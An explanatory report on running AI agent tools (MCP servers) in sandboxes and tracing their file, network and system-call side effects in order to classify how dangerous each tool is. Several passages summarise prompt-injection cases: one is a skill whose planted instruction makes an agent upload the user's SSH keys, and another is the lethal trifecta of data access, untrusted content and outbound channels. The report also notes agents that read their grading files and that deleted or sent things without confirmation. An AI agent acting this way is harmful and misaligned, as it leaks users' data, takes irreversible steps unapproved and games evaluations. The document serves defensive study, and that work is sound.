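# Running AI agent tools in a sandbox to observe their side effects

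## Agent tools, side effects and consequence classes

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions and reading the results. The model only produces text, so it acts on the world through agent tools. An agent tool is a named operation, such as reading a file or sending a message, that the agent calls with arguments and ordinary program code carries out. A side effect is anything that a call reads, changes or sends outside the tool's own process, other than the result it returns. Opening a calendar to find a free hour is a minor side effect. Cancelling a customer's order, or copying a private document to a public site, can be difficult or impossible to put right. Some operators therefore let an agent call harmless tools freely but hold calls to dangerous ones until a person approves them, so they need a way to tell which tools are dangerous.

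One way to infer how serious a tool's side effects can be is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting outside systems. The operator keeps a trace, which is a record of the tool's file changes, network traffic and system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file). How reliable the inference is depends on whether the recorded events reveal consequences at all, how much behaviour the test runs miss, how much behaviour depends on the environment, and whether tools act differently when observed.

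### How an agent calls a tool

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic counts more than 700 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools through the protocol, and the client is the application that runs the agent. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), by the protocol's lead maintainers, announced the revision described here in July 2026. In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) moved the protocol to two releases a year, so details may change.

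Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies a short exchange of messages. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, a schema for its arguments and any annotations about its behaviour that the server's author supplied. The model picks a tool from this list and fills in the arguments. The client then sends these in a `tools/call` request, the server runs the operation, and the client passes the result back to the model. A weather tool called with "New York" might return a line about temperature and cloud. If the server also wrote a log file or contacted an advertising network, the protocol does not require it to report that in the result. The list of tools can also change, so a judgement about a tool applies to the version the server offered at the time.

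Approval comes after the model chooses a tool and before the client sends the `tools/call` request. The protocol prescribes no interface for approval, but it recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. A server can also pause mid-call to request more input from the user. ITmedia's account of Anthropic's November 2026 release lists spending money and deleting data as intended uses of this feature. It protects the user only if the server's developer has implemented it.

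Approving a tool call lets it run but does not limit which files the server process then touches. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *My Credentials, Please*, a study of file access by MCP servers, that a server running on the user's own machine typically has all of that user's file permissions.

Agents also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads and follows. A skill might contain a company's step-by-step procedure for handling refunds. Claude, Anthropic's model, loads a skill only when a task needs it, and since November 2026 it has been able to receive skills from MCP servers in a public test version. A skill's side effects come from its scripts and from the tool calls the agent makes while following the instructions, not from the instructions themselves. This makes them harder to determine in advance than the side effects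 of a tool with one operation and a fixed list of arguments.

### Sorting tools by consequence

Holding every call for approval would be the simple policy, and it is one that people tire of. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on tool annotations, describes two camps among the protocol's users: developers of autonomous agents, who regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, and enterprise customers, who want tools to carry more information about risk than they do now. Approving everything has its own cost, since agents do take drastic steps unasked. An operator who wants something in between needs consequence classes, labels for how serious a tool's side effects can be. A workable set has five:

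- **Read only.** The call looks at data and changes nothing, as in listing the events in a calendar.
- **Reversible change.** The call alters something that the user can restore, as in moving an event to another day.
- **Irreversible change.** The call destroys or commits something for good, as in deleting a file that has no backup.
- **Data sent outside.** The call passes information to a party beyond the operator's control, as in sending an email. No backup brings the information back.
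- **Code execution.** The call runs a program or command contained in its arguments, so its side effects can be whatever the account's permissions allow.

An operator might approve the read-only and reversible classes automatically and hold the other three. The ranking depends partly on policy. A hospital may fear a leaked record more than a deleted one, while a newspaper could well be more worried about deletions from its archive than leaks.

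MCP has a vocabulary of its own for this purpose. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the reference for the data types in the protocol's Python kit, gives a display title and four yes-or-no annotations:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes and not only additions | true |
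| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the environment | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The annotations on destruction and repetition apply only to tools that are not read-only. A client that follows the pessimistic defaults will treat a tool without annotations as one that may destroy things, do further harm when called again, and reach the outside world.

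All of these annotations are hints. Under the specification, clients must regard them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can declare `readOnlyHint: true` and still delete the user's files. The reference for the Python kit adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from an untrusted server. While the annotations were under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust, and the maintainers decided to let each client choose how much weight to give the hints. In practice, according to Model Context Protocol, many servers ship without annotations, clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults, and most clients trust any server the user has installed. Tracing is appealing largely because it provides evidence about a tool without relying on its author's claims.

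Even accurate annotations would not map neatly onto the five classes. The protocol distinguishes additive from destructive changes, not reversible from irreversible ones. Moving a calendar event is not purely additive, because it overwrites the old time, but the user can move the event back. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but nobody can unsend it. `openWorldHint` covers both what a tool sends out and what it brings in, such as hostile instructions from a web page, so a true value does not establish that private data leaves. No annotation covers code execution, so a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands would have the same four values as a tool whose author never filled them in.

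In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office and a simulated shop in which every tool declares one of four effects. A *pure* tool computes its answer only from its arguments, for example the date of next Friday. A *read* tool looks at stored state, and a *write* tool changes it in a way that someone can correct later. A *destructive* tool does something that nobody can undo: it removes data, reaches other people or moves money. The classes are based on consequence, not mechanism, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. Each effect has a rule for the agent. Before a write, the agent should read the state it is about to change, and before a destructive call, it should propose the action and wait for the user to confirm.

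| Consequence class | Closest MCP annotations | Closest effect in Kovalenko and Redchych |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | `readOnlyHint` true | Pure or read |
| Reversible change | `readOnlyHint` false, `destructiveHint` false | Write |
| Irreversible change | `readOnlyHint` false, `destructiveHint` true | Destructive |
| Data sent outside | `openWorldHint` true | Destructive, if it reaches other people |
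| Code execution | None | None |

The four-effect scheme counts leaks as destruction, which is reasonable in an office where data leaves mainly by email. It fits less well with a tool that fetches a web page at an address the agent supplies. Such a call changes nothing and reaches no human reader in the ordinary sense, but it can leak a password contained in the address. MCP and Kovalenko and Redchych both record whether repeating a call repeats the harm, which the five classes leave out. This matters when an agent is unsure whether its first attempt went through. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li (2026), in which leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt's outcome was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

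Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the tools themselves, so their declarations of the tools' effects are true. An operator who installs someone else's server doesn't have that assurance. True labels also aren't enough to make an agent careful. On one set of test tasks, the untrained model deleted or sent something 94 times without the user's confirmation. When Kovalenko and Redchych added the effects to the descriptions of tools that a model had not seen in training, the model became only slightly better at asking first. A consequence class is more dependable when the client enforces it than when the model is relied on to follow it.

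Labeling each tool separately also leaves out the risk of combining them. A tool that searches email is read-only under any of these schemes, but whether it is dangerous depends on what else the agent can call in the same session. The programmer Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can plant instructions in a calendar invitation may get an agent with all three to read the data and send it out.

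### From test runs to a class

Static and dynamic analysis can both be used to find out what a tool does without relying on its author's description. Static analysis examines the code without running it. It can cover branches that tests might miss, but it often can't trace what happens after the tool calls a library or a remote service, and it may flag dangers that never occur. Dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs. It shows what happened, including inside libraries, but only for the runs that took place. Huang and colleagues use both on `git_add`, a tool that stages files for the version-control program Git. They read the source and find that the tool passes its list of files to a library without checking that they are inside the project. They then run the tool to find out whether this returns the contents of an outside file to the agent.

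To show the weakness of dynamic analysis, let *t* be a tool, *a* the arguments of one call and *s* the state of the environment when the call begins. The state includes the files on the machine, the records in any account the tool can reach, the clock and the replies that remote services would give. Let E(t, a, s) be the set of side effects of that call. These depend on the state, so identical calls can do different things. In an example from the MCP specification, a shop's server stores the contents of each basket under an identifier that may expire after a day, so the same call that adds an item on Monday can fail on Wednesday.

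The tool's reach is everything it could do in use:

Reach(t) = ⋃ E(t, a, s), over all *a* in A(t) and all *s* in S(t)

Here A(t) is the set of arguments that the tool may receive and S(t) the set of starting states that it may meet. One test run tries one pair (a, s), a test configuration. After *n* runs the tester has seen

Observed(t) = E(t, a₁, s₁) ∪ … ∪ E(t, aₙ, sₙ)

and, provided that the test configurations are ones the tool could meet in use, this is a subset of Reach(t). It is usually a small one. A tool with ten on-off options has 1,024 combinations of them before anyone has chosen a file or a starting state.

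Now rank the consequence classes from least to most serious, and give the tool the class of its worst side effect. The worst item in a subset cannot be worse than the worst item in the whole set, so

class of Observed(t) ≤ class of Reach(t)

and the class that a tester infers is a lower bound on the true one. Take a hypothetical tool that copies new files from one folder to another and has a "mirror" option, which also deletes from the destination anything that the source lacks. With the option off, the tool only adds files. With the option on and nothing surplus in the destination, it still only adds files. It deletes when the option is on *and* the destination holds something extra. A tester who never sets up that combination will label the tool a reversible change, one class too low, and every trace behind the label will be correct.

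The lower bound holds only if the tool caused each recorded event and the tester put each event in the right class. Missed events do not invalidate the bound, because they can only lower the inferred class. A false event can invalidate it, for instance when a background process in the sandbox deletes a file and the tracer attributes the deletion to the tool. An unrealistic test can also invalidate it, such as one that gives the tool administrator rights it would never have in use. The classes do not have to be ranked. An operator who cannot decide whether a leak is worse than a deletion can keep a set of labels for each tool, and by the same reasoning the observed set will be a subset of the true set.

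An operator who approves calls automatically wants to know that the tool will do nothing worse than, say, make a reversible change, which is an upper bound on its effects. Sandbox runs give only a lower bound. One recorded deletion proves that a tool can delete, but a tool that deletes nothing in a hundred runs may still be able to.

Huang and colleagues use similar notation in the paper on their scanner, MCP-FSD. They write E(t, a) for the files that a call reads or writes, and Reach(t) for the union of these sets over all arguments that an attacker could steer. They consider a tool at fault when its reach exceeds the permissions that its description and deployment justify. They hold the filesystem's starting state fixed as part of a "deployment context", which also includes the server's version and launch settings. In this report, E(t, a, s) includes the starting state as a variable, and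 it covers side effects of every kind and arguments from any source. A fixed state suits a search for vulnerabilities in a known installation, but a consequence class that is meant to apply to a tool on any machine has to account for states that the tester never saw.

There are three views on how to handle the gap between what a tool does in observed runs and what it could do. The first is that operators should profile tools in advance, because enough well-chosen runs will give a class good enough to decide which calls need approval. The second, more cautious view is that a recorded side effect can raise a tool's class, but a trace that shows none should never lower it. The third is that a single class for the whole tool is not very reliable, so operators should check and confine each real call, with its actual arguments and state.

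## How a tool is run in a sandbox and its side effects recorded

Inferring a tool's class requires a reliable record of its side effects. The agent's log may not be enough, because it lists every call with its arguments and result but not necessarily what the tool did in between.

### What an agent's log leaves out

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. The paper illustrates the need for this with a citation-checking skill that has one malicious instruction added, which tells the agent to run a script called `sync_cache.sh` before reporting. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and then performs the expected check. The agent's log shows only one command that finished successfully, but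 the system records show the transfer program `curl` opening the key file `id_rsa` and connecting to `drop.example.net`. The log also omits such details when the code is harmless. In one ordinary run, the agent wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and the system records contain 35 connections for what the log lists as a single entry.

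Bühler and colleagues then ran five kinds of attack from a benchmark called Skill-Inject, each in a script that comes with a skill. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy's rules raised an alert in 14 of those 18 runs, and in none of the 32 runs without an attack. All four misses were the same attack, a script that adds an attacker's server to the settings of a Git repository. The script changes a file in the folder where the agent may write, and no data leaves until the agent later pushes its code, so none of the rules matched. A tracer can record the system calls needed to change the file, so the misses were due to the rules rather than a limit on what could be observed.

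A correct answer doesn't show that the agent did only what the task required. Bühler and colleagues collected 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. Two of the researchers read the system records and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88, including six in which the agent had read the files used to grade it.

The model may receive even less information than the log suggests. Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, took 52 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, agent tools and the libraries these depend on. They built an input to trigger each one and followed the run from the tool call to the text that the model reads. In 51 cases the vulnerability had a real effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder. Only 32 of these effects appeared in the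 text, so someone reading only that text would have missed the other 19 (37%). Of those 19, 15 entered the path by which the tool returns its result, but the client lost them by redacting text or by converting images and attachments to another form. The other four never entered that path.

That percentage comes from cases that Ji and colleagues chose for their known flaws, so it doesn't estimate the rate for tools in general. In nearly two thirds of the cases, the flaw exposed information, which a tool will often return in its result, so side effects that don't appear in the result could well be more common in ordinary use. In a second set of cases, they compared their own system with MCP-BiFlow, a detector that follows data through MCP requests and results. MCP-BiFlow found all 18 effects that entered the return path and none of the ten that stayed on the machine, which a tester can find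 only by observing the machine.

### From malware sandboxes to software packages

Security researchers developed the method for malicious programs, whose developers are unlikely to describe them honestly. *TTAnalyze* (Bayer, 2005), a thesis written in Vienna, describes an early system that runs a Windows program inside an emulator, a computer simulated in software, and records the system calls and Windows functions the program uses. Bayer, Moser and colleagues explain in a later paper that TTAnalyze does not modify the program, which makes the system harder for malware to detect. Bayer (2009) names it as the predecessor of Anubis, a malware-analysis system from the same group.

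*Toward Automated Dynamic Malware Analysis Using CWSandbox* (Willems, Holz and Freiling, 2007) describes a sandbox that overwrites the beginning of Windows functions in memory, so that each call passes through monitoring code first. This technique, called hooking, is faster than emulation, but the hooks are in the malware's own memory, so the malware can look for them. Cuckoo, an open-source sandbox, combined hooks with virtual machines. Automation mattered because of the volume of malware. *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, 2012) reports that antivirus companies commonly received thousands of new samples a day and had to pick out new threats from variants of known ones.

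The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, applied the method to ordinary software packages. Its *Package Analysis* project monitors public repositories, runs each new package in a sandbox and records which files it accesses, which addresses it connects to and which commands it runs. The project publishes the results in an open database and compares versions over time, in case a package that used to be safe begins to act suspiciously. *Introducing Package Analysis* (Brown and Wheeler, 2022) reported that the prototype had found more than 200 malicious packages in a month. Most contained a simple script that ran during installation and sent the script's author a few details about the machine. Brown and Wheeler suspect that security researchers seeking rewards had planted most of the packages, and none of the people who planted them had tried to disguise what the packages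 did. The results therefore show that the method catches undisguised behaviour at scale, but they give little evidence of how well it catches software that conceals what it does.

*OSPtrack* (2025) is a dataset of 9,461 reports on packages run in isolation, 1,962 of them on malicious packages. The reports cover files, network sockets, commands and domain name lookups. Most packages in such collections are harmless, so the results are useful for more than finding malware.

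In *Pack-A-Mal*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extend Package Analysis and describe its three phases: installing the package, importing it into a program, and executing it. The last phase is harder because most of a package's functions do nothing until a program calls them with suitable arguments. An MCP server's tools are easier to execute because the tester can work from the server's reply to `tools/list`.

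### One test from installation to reset

A hypothetical tool, `archive_notes(folder, older_than_days)`, copies old notes from a folder to an archive and deletes the originals. It also uploads the archive if the environment variable `SYNC_TOKEN`, a named setting the tool receives when it starts, contains a password for a backup service. The tool's description is only "Archives old notes", and the tester does not have the source code.

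The tester first installs and starts the server. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) automated this for ten real MCP servers with 122 tools in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. Their system, GrantBox, needs the address of the server's code, the setup and start commands, and the environment variables. It downloads the code, installs its dependencies, and adjusts file paths so the server can find its files inside the container. It then checks the process and its network port and requests the list of tools to confirm that the server is working.

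AgentSpy starts recording after the last preparation step and stops before it copies out the results, which keeps the tester's own activity out of the trace. This recording also leaves out anything the installer did. Installation can have side effects, as with the packages Brown and Wheeler found, so it needs a separate recording.

The next step is to generate the tool's arguments. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this from the schema, by type. A text field gets a unique marker, a field that looks like a path gets the path of a planted file, a number gets a small constant, a yes-or-no field gets "true", and a field with fixed options gets the first of them. These rules produce valid calls but not necessarily useful ones. For `archive_notes`, they would supply the path of a file where the tool needs a folder, and the call would probably fail. *MCP-SandboxScan* also skips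 tools whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing or running things. That is prudent for its purpose, which is to find leaks into the model's context, but a tester who wants to assign consequence classes most needs to test those tools.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) uses hostile arguments instead, such as shell commands and paths that lead outside the permitted folder. These can expose vulnerabilities, but realistic arguments are better for learning what a tool does in normal use. A realistic call here would be `archive_notes("/home/test/notes", 30)`.

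The tester also creates three notes for the call to work on, sets the dates of two of them back several months, and puts a canary in each. A canary is a unique fake value, such as a false password, planted so that its later appearance shows where data went. Tan and colleagues use different canaries for environment variables, files and arguments so that they can match a value in a result to its source. In their study of file access by MCP servers, Huang and colleagues likewise used only fake credentials and reset the installation between cases.

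Not every tool allows such preparation. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a large study of attacks through MCP, could not use canaries for all tools, because some rely on outside resources that the experimenters did not control. Zhang and colleagues found that a server for managing Alibaba's cloud needs real cloud infrastructure, which someone has to set up and fill with data. Servers that other people host are even harder to observe, because a tester can choose the arguments and read the replies but cannot install a recorder on the owner's machine. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 such servers, out of 640 confirmed MCP servers on the public internet.

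Before calling the tool, the tester must decide how to handle its network traffic. Blocking all traffic is safest, but a tool that can't reach its service may stop before it does anything of interest. A fake service keeps some tools running if its replies are convincing. An open connection gives the most realistic run, but data can actually leave the sandbox. When Vu and colleagues analysed a malicious package in their sandbox, the package sent an SSH key to a server standing in for the attacker's. A sandbox with an open connection should therefore contain no real secrets.

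The tester then starts the recorders, sends the `tools/call` request and saves the reply. Recording has to continue for a while afterwards, because a tool can return its result and leave work running in the background. The tester has to judge how long to wait. Vu and colleagues kept Package Analysis's default run of ten seconds, which would miss an upload the server makes once a minute.

Finally, the tester compares the files from before and after the run, saves the trace and resets the environment. AgentSpy starts every run from the same unchanged disk image, and GrantBox can reset or rebuild its container. Neither method undoes changes elsewhere, so if the tool has sent an email or added an event to a test account, the tester has to clean up that account separately. Otherwise, the next run will begin in a different state.

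### Recording system calls

System calls go to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, a tester has three common ways to record them.

The utility `strace` pauses a process at each system call and records the call's name, arguments and result. When a tool deletes a note, the output shows an `unlinkat` call with the path and a code for success or failure. `strace` can also follow processes the tool starts. The output is detailed and easy to read, but the pauses slow the tool, sometimes enough to make it time out.

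eBPF is a facility for loading small programs into the Linux kernel, which runs them whenever a chosen event occurs. The tool does not have to pause. Anand, in *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, attaches such programs to three events: opening a file, starting a program and making an outgoing connection. Anand's slides claim that the kernel "sees everything", but an eBPF recorder captures only the events to which someone has attached a program. The connection hook in the talk covers TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. A tool that hid data in lookups of internet names, which normally use a different protocol called UDP, would not trigger it.

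The Linux kernel's audit system logs system calls that match a list of rules. AgentSpy uses it to compare an agent's behaviour across runs, with rules that cover only the agent's user account and processes. To keep the log manageable, Bühler and colleagues leave out frequent calls whose log entries would name no file, host or program. Most of these calls act on a file that is already open, so the log shows that a process opened a file for writing, but not what or how much it wrote.

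Recording need not slow an agent much. Bühler and colleagues timed twelve tasks, running each ten times with their monitoring tools and ten times without, and found no significant difference in running time. The agent's running time varied so much that the test could have detected only large delays. Recording might slow a tool call that lasts a few milliseconds proportionally more.

All three recorders miss what a program does between system calls. Kruegel points out in *Full System Emulation* that a malware sandbox with this kind of recorder can show that a program read a file but not how it processed the data. If a tool reads a password, encrypts it and sends the result, the trace contains a read and a connection but nothing that links them. A program can also map a file into its memory and then change the contents without a separate call for each change. Checking an environment variable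 requires no system call, and neither does reading the clock on most Linux machines.

### Recording file changes and network traffic

A layered filesystem records the net result of a tool's actions on files, which is shorter and often easier to interpret than the sequence of system calls. OverlayFS, the usual choice on Linux, places an empty writable layer over a read-only one, and the tool sees the two as a single filesystem. When the tool changes an existing file, the kernel first copies it to the writable layer and changes the copy. When the tool deletes a file, the kernel leaves a marker in the writable layer that hides the original. After the run, the writable layer records everything the tool added, changed or removed. The tester can discard this layer to restore the starting state.

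The writable layer holds only the net result of a run, so it doesn't show what the tool read or any temporary file it created and then deleted. It can also overstate what changed, because changing only a file's permissions may copy the whole file to the writable layer. Comparing the copy with the original shows whether the contents changed. The overlay doesn't capture changes to files on a remote server or in a folder shared from outside it.

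The basic way to record network traffic is packet capture, which copies every packet that crosses the sandbox's network connection. It shows the address, time and amount of data. AgentSpy processes the captured traffic with a program called Zeek to match the numerical addresses in the audit log to host names. The packets' contents are usually unreadable because most programs encrypt their connections, so searching them for a canary will normally find nothing even if the tool has leaked it.

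An intercepting proxy can record the contents of encrypted requests. It sits between the tool and the outside server, presents its own certificate to the tool, decrypts each request, and encrypts it again for the real destination. GrantBox uses an interceptor to record outgoing web requests, including the authorisation steps and the parameters that a tool passes to a service. If `archive_notes` uploaded its archive, packet capture would show an address and a few kilobytes of traffic, while a proxy could recover the archive and the token. The proxy works only for protocols it supports and for tools that accept its certificate. Some programs accept only a particular certificate and will not connect without it.

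### Isolating the tool

The sandbox has to contain the tool without interfering with the recorders. The main options differ in which kernel handles the tool's system calls.

| Isolation | Kernel that answers the tool | Where to record system calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host machine's own | On the host | A flaw in the kernel may let the tool escape |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program | In gVisor | Some tools need features that it lacks |
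| Small virtual machine | A separate one inside the virtual machine | Inside the virtual machine | A tool with administrator rights could stop the recorder |

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, network and other processes. It starts quickly and suits tools that may do harm by accident, but not malicious ones. Recording can weaken a container's isolation. For example, mcp-sec-audit, a system built by Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, records activity in containers with eBPF and requires the containers to be privileged, which switches off much of the protection that separates them from the host.

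gVisor answers most of the tool's system calls itself and passes only a limited set of its own to the host. A recorder on the host would therefore log gVisor's calls and not the tool's. Package Analysis runs each package in a gVisor container inside another container, and extracts the files, addresses and commands from a log in the format of `strace`.

AgentSpy runs the tool and the recorders inside a small virtual machine, using Firecracker. This gives the tool a complete Linux system, so it is more likely to work as it would on a user's computer. A tester worried about tampering can also capture network packets on the host, where the tool can't reach the recorder without escaping the virtual machine.

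### Matching events to a call

A system call trace records the ID of the process that made each call, but not the ID of the MCP request that led to it. That process may not be the server. If the server handles a request by starting another program, such as `tar`, the files that program opens are also side effects of the request.

Anand's solution uses a table in the kernel. When a request arrives, the server's process number goes into the table with the request's identifier. Whenever a process in the table starts another, an eBPF program gives the new process the same identifier. Every later event from any of these processes is then attributed to that request, no matter how many generations separate the process from the server. But a busy server may handle many requests at once in a single process, and the table can hold only one identifier per process. In a sandbox, the tester avoids this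 problem by sending one call at a time.

Recording only the server and its descendant processes still misses some side effects. A tool may ask a database or scheduler that was already running to delete something, and that process is not a descendant of the server. The tester can catch such cases by recording every process in the sandbox, but the record will then include background activity unrelated to the tool. In tests by Ji and colleagues, their system missed one of 28 real effects, a change to outside state that they could not reliably tie to the tool call.

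Comparing two runs helps separate the tool's effects from background activity. Ji and colleagues run the vulnerable and repaired versions of a program with the same input and settings, and look for differences. When they left out the repaired version, false alarms rose from one to five among the 22 cases with no real effect. An ordinary tool has no repaired version, but the tester can start the server and record for the same length of time without making a call. Anything that appears both in this recording and in the recording with the call probably does not come from the call.

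Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested mcp-sec-audit on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, and the sandbox runs flagged all nine. However, five servers with quite different flaws, from misleading names to outdated libraries, received the same risk score of 60.7 out of 100. The score may mostly reflect activity common to all five, such as starting up. The test included no harmless servers, whose scores could have ruled this out.

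### A trace of archive_notes

The invented tool now runs with two old notes and one recent note in the folder, and with no sync token. A simplified trace, after subtraction of an idle run, might look like this:

```
Process      System call  Object                               Action
server 210   openat       /home/test/notes                     read folder
server 210   statx        plan.md, ideas.md, today.md          read dates
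server 210   openat       /tmp/list.txt                        create
server 210   clone        process 214                          start child
tar 214      execve       /usr/bin/tar                         run program
tar 214      openat       /tmp/list.txt                        read
tar 214      openat       /home/test/notes/plan.md             read
tar 214      openat       /home/test/notes/ideas.md            read
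tar 214      openat       /home/test/archive/notes.tar.gz      create
server 210   unlinkat     /home/test/notes/plan.md             delete
server 210   unlinkat     /home/test/notes/ideas.md            delete
server 210   unlinkat     /tmp/list.txt                        delete
```

The tool returns "Archived 2 notes", which doesn't mention deletion. The writable layer contains one new file, the archive, and markers for the two deleted notes. It has no trace of `list.txt`, which the server created and removed during the run. The packet capture is empty. Process 214 is a child of the server, so its events are also part of the call.

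The trace shows that the tool can delete files, but not whether the user could recover the notes, because the recorded calls identify the archive but not its contents. The tester can check by unpacking the archive and looking for the two canaries.

The upload left no evidence because the server looked for `SYNC_TOKEN` in its own memory, found nothing and carried on. If it had looked for the token in a file, the trace would contain a failed attempt to open that file, and the tester might have thought to plant a fake token and call the tool again.

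## The case for profiling a tool before anyone uses it

One run of `archive_notes` shows what the tool does with one set of arguments on one machine. Advocates of profiling would run it many times, systematically vary the arguments and starting state, and condense the results into a description of its effects. Someone would need to do this only once for each version of a tool. Any operator could then look up a call in the description and decide whether it needs approval, without running anything.

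This approach, which researchers call specification mining, infers a description of a program's behaviour from observations of its runs. Early systems recorded how working programs used a library and summarised the frequent patterns, assuming that working programs mostly follow the library's rules. The best evidence that the approach can describe side effects comes from Caruca, a research system from October 2025 that profiles command-line programs such as `rm`, which deletes files, and `cp`, which copies them. Like many agent tools, these are finished programs that take arguments, change files and rarely report everything they did, although they are not MCP tools. Caruca works from a command's documentation and its runs, without needing the source code.

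### What a description makes possible

Some designs for safer agents already assume that each tool has a description, whose main parts are a precondition (what must be true before a call) and a postcondition (what is true afterwards). In *Soteria* (2026), every tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. A run is acceptable only if each call meets its tool's precondition and the whole sequence of calls satisfies a set of safety rules. Someone has to supply these descriptions for every tool the agent can use.

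With good descriptions of commands, a program can work out the consequences of a script before anyone runs it. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues present SaSh, which does this for shell scripts, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. When SaSh reaches a command, it looks up the command's specification and applies the effects to a model of the filesystem. One of its test cases is an updater for the games platform Steam that deleted users' files in 2015. The updater searched for its own installation folder, stored the location in a variable and, more than 300 lines later, deleted everything in that folder. If the search failed, the variable was empty and the deletion started from the top of the filesystem. SaSh follows both outcomes of the search, applies the specification of `rm`, and warns that the script may delete everything.

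SaSh found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts and gave no false warnings on the repaired versions. An approval system could use specifications in the same way to check a script that an agent has just written, but it would need a different default. SaSh treats a command without a specification as having no effects, which keeps false warnings down in a bug finder but would let an unknown tool through an approval system as harmless.

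Lazarek and colleagues wrote SaSh's specifications by hand, so the 115 bugs are evidence that specifications are useful, but not that automatically mined ones are good enough. The researchers name automated synthesis as one way to produce more specifications. Caruca's developers, some of whom also worked on SaSh, claim that Caruca already supplies the full specifications for a related analyser called Shseer.

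### How Caruca profiles a command

First, Caruca uses a language model to turn the command's manual page or help text into a grammar of its arguments. The grammar lists the flags and options and gives each value a type, such as a path, an integer or a choice from a fixed list. Manuals usually describe the form of arguments more clearly than the command's behaviour, so Caruca learns the behaviour from the test runs instead of asking the model. If the grammar is invalid, Caruca sends the error back to the model, which gets up to three attempts in total.

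To test this stage, two graduate students spent 80 person-hours on reference grammars for 120 commands. The model's grammars matched 116 of them exactly. One of the four mismatches was for `sort`, where the model left out three options, including one that specifies a program for compressing temporary files. `sort` runs whatever program is specified, so a profile based on that grammar would miss a way to execute code. Agent tools have an advantage here because an MCP server already supplies a schema for each tool's arguments.

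Next, a generator pairs each invocation (a command with particular arguments) with a filesystem state. If an argument takes one of a fixed list of values, the generator tries them all, and for an integer it tries −1, 0 and 1. For a path, it tries a file, an empty directory, a directory with one item in it, and a path where nothing exists. It tests missing paths both with and without an existing parent directory, because `mkdir`, which creates directories, normally succeeds only if the parent exists. The generator fills files with prose, arithmetic, structured data or images, since a search that finds no matches shows little about what the search command does.

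By default, Caruca tries at most four flags or options at a time to keep the number of combinations manageable. Its developers based this limit on more than 49,000 shell scripts from GitHub, in which 99.6% of invocations used two or fewer.

Caruca then runs each pair in a fresh sandbox, which it deletes before the next run. OverlayFS captures file changes in a writable layer, and `strace` records a narrow set of system calls involving files and the current directory. After the run, Caruca compares the writable layer with the original files and classifies each difference, for example as a file created, modified, removed or replaced with a directory.

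In the last stage, rules turn the records into specifications. Suppose that the facts s₁, …, sₖ describe the starting state of a run, such as "`p` is a directory", and that the run made the changes m₁, …, mⱼ. Caruca writes the precondition P and postcondition Q as

P = s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₖ  and  Q = m₁ ∨ … ∨ mⱼ

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The postcondition also includes whether the command reported success. An operator can read Q as a list of changes to expect when the command starts in that state.

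Other rules compare several runs. For example, Caruca runs `cat`, which prints files, on two files together and then on each one separately. If joining the separate outputs gives the same result, Caruca records that the job can be split, which a single trace would not show.

### What the runs show about rm

The effect of `rm` depends on its flags and on what its path points to. `-r` lets it delete directories with their contents, and `-f` stops it from reporting an error when there is nothing to delete.

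| The path `p` points to | `rm p` | `rm -r p` | `rm -f p` | `rm -rf p` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| A directory | Fails | Deletes it and its contents | Fails | Deletes it and its contents |
| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Succeeds, changes nothing | Succeeds, changes nothing |

A tester who ran only `rm p` on a directory would see the command fail and change nothing. A tester who used the flags but only on files would see one file deleted each time and never learn that `-r` can remove a whole directory tree. Varying both the flags and the filesystem shows how the effect depends on their combination.

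The table is a small extract. Counting the command's other flags and the full range of filesystem states, `rm` has 8,749,056 configurations. Running them sequentially at 0.01 seconds each would take about a day.

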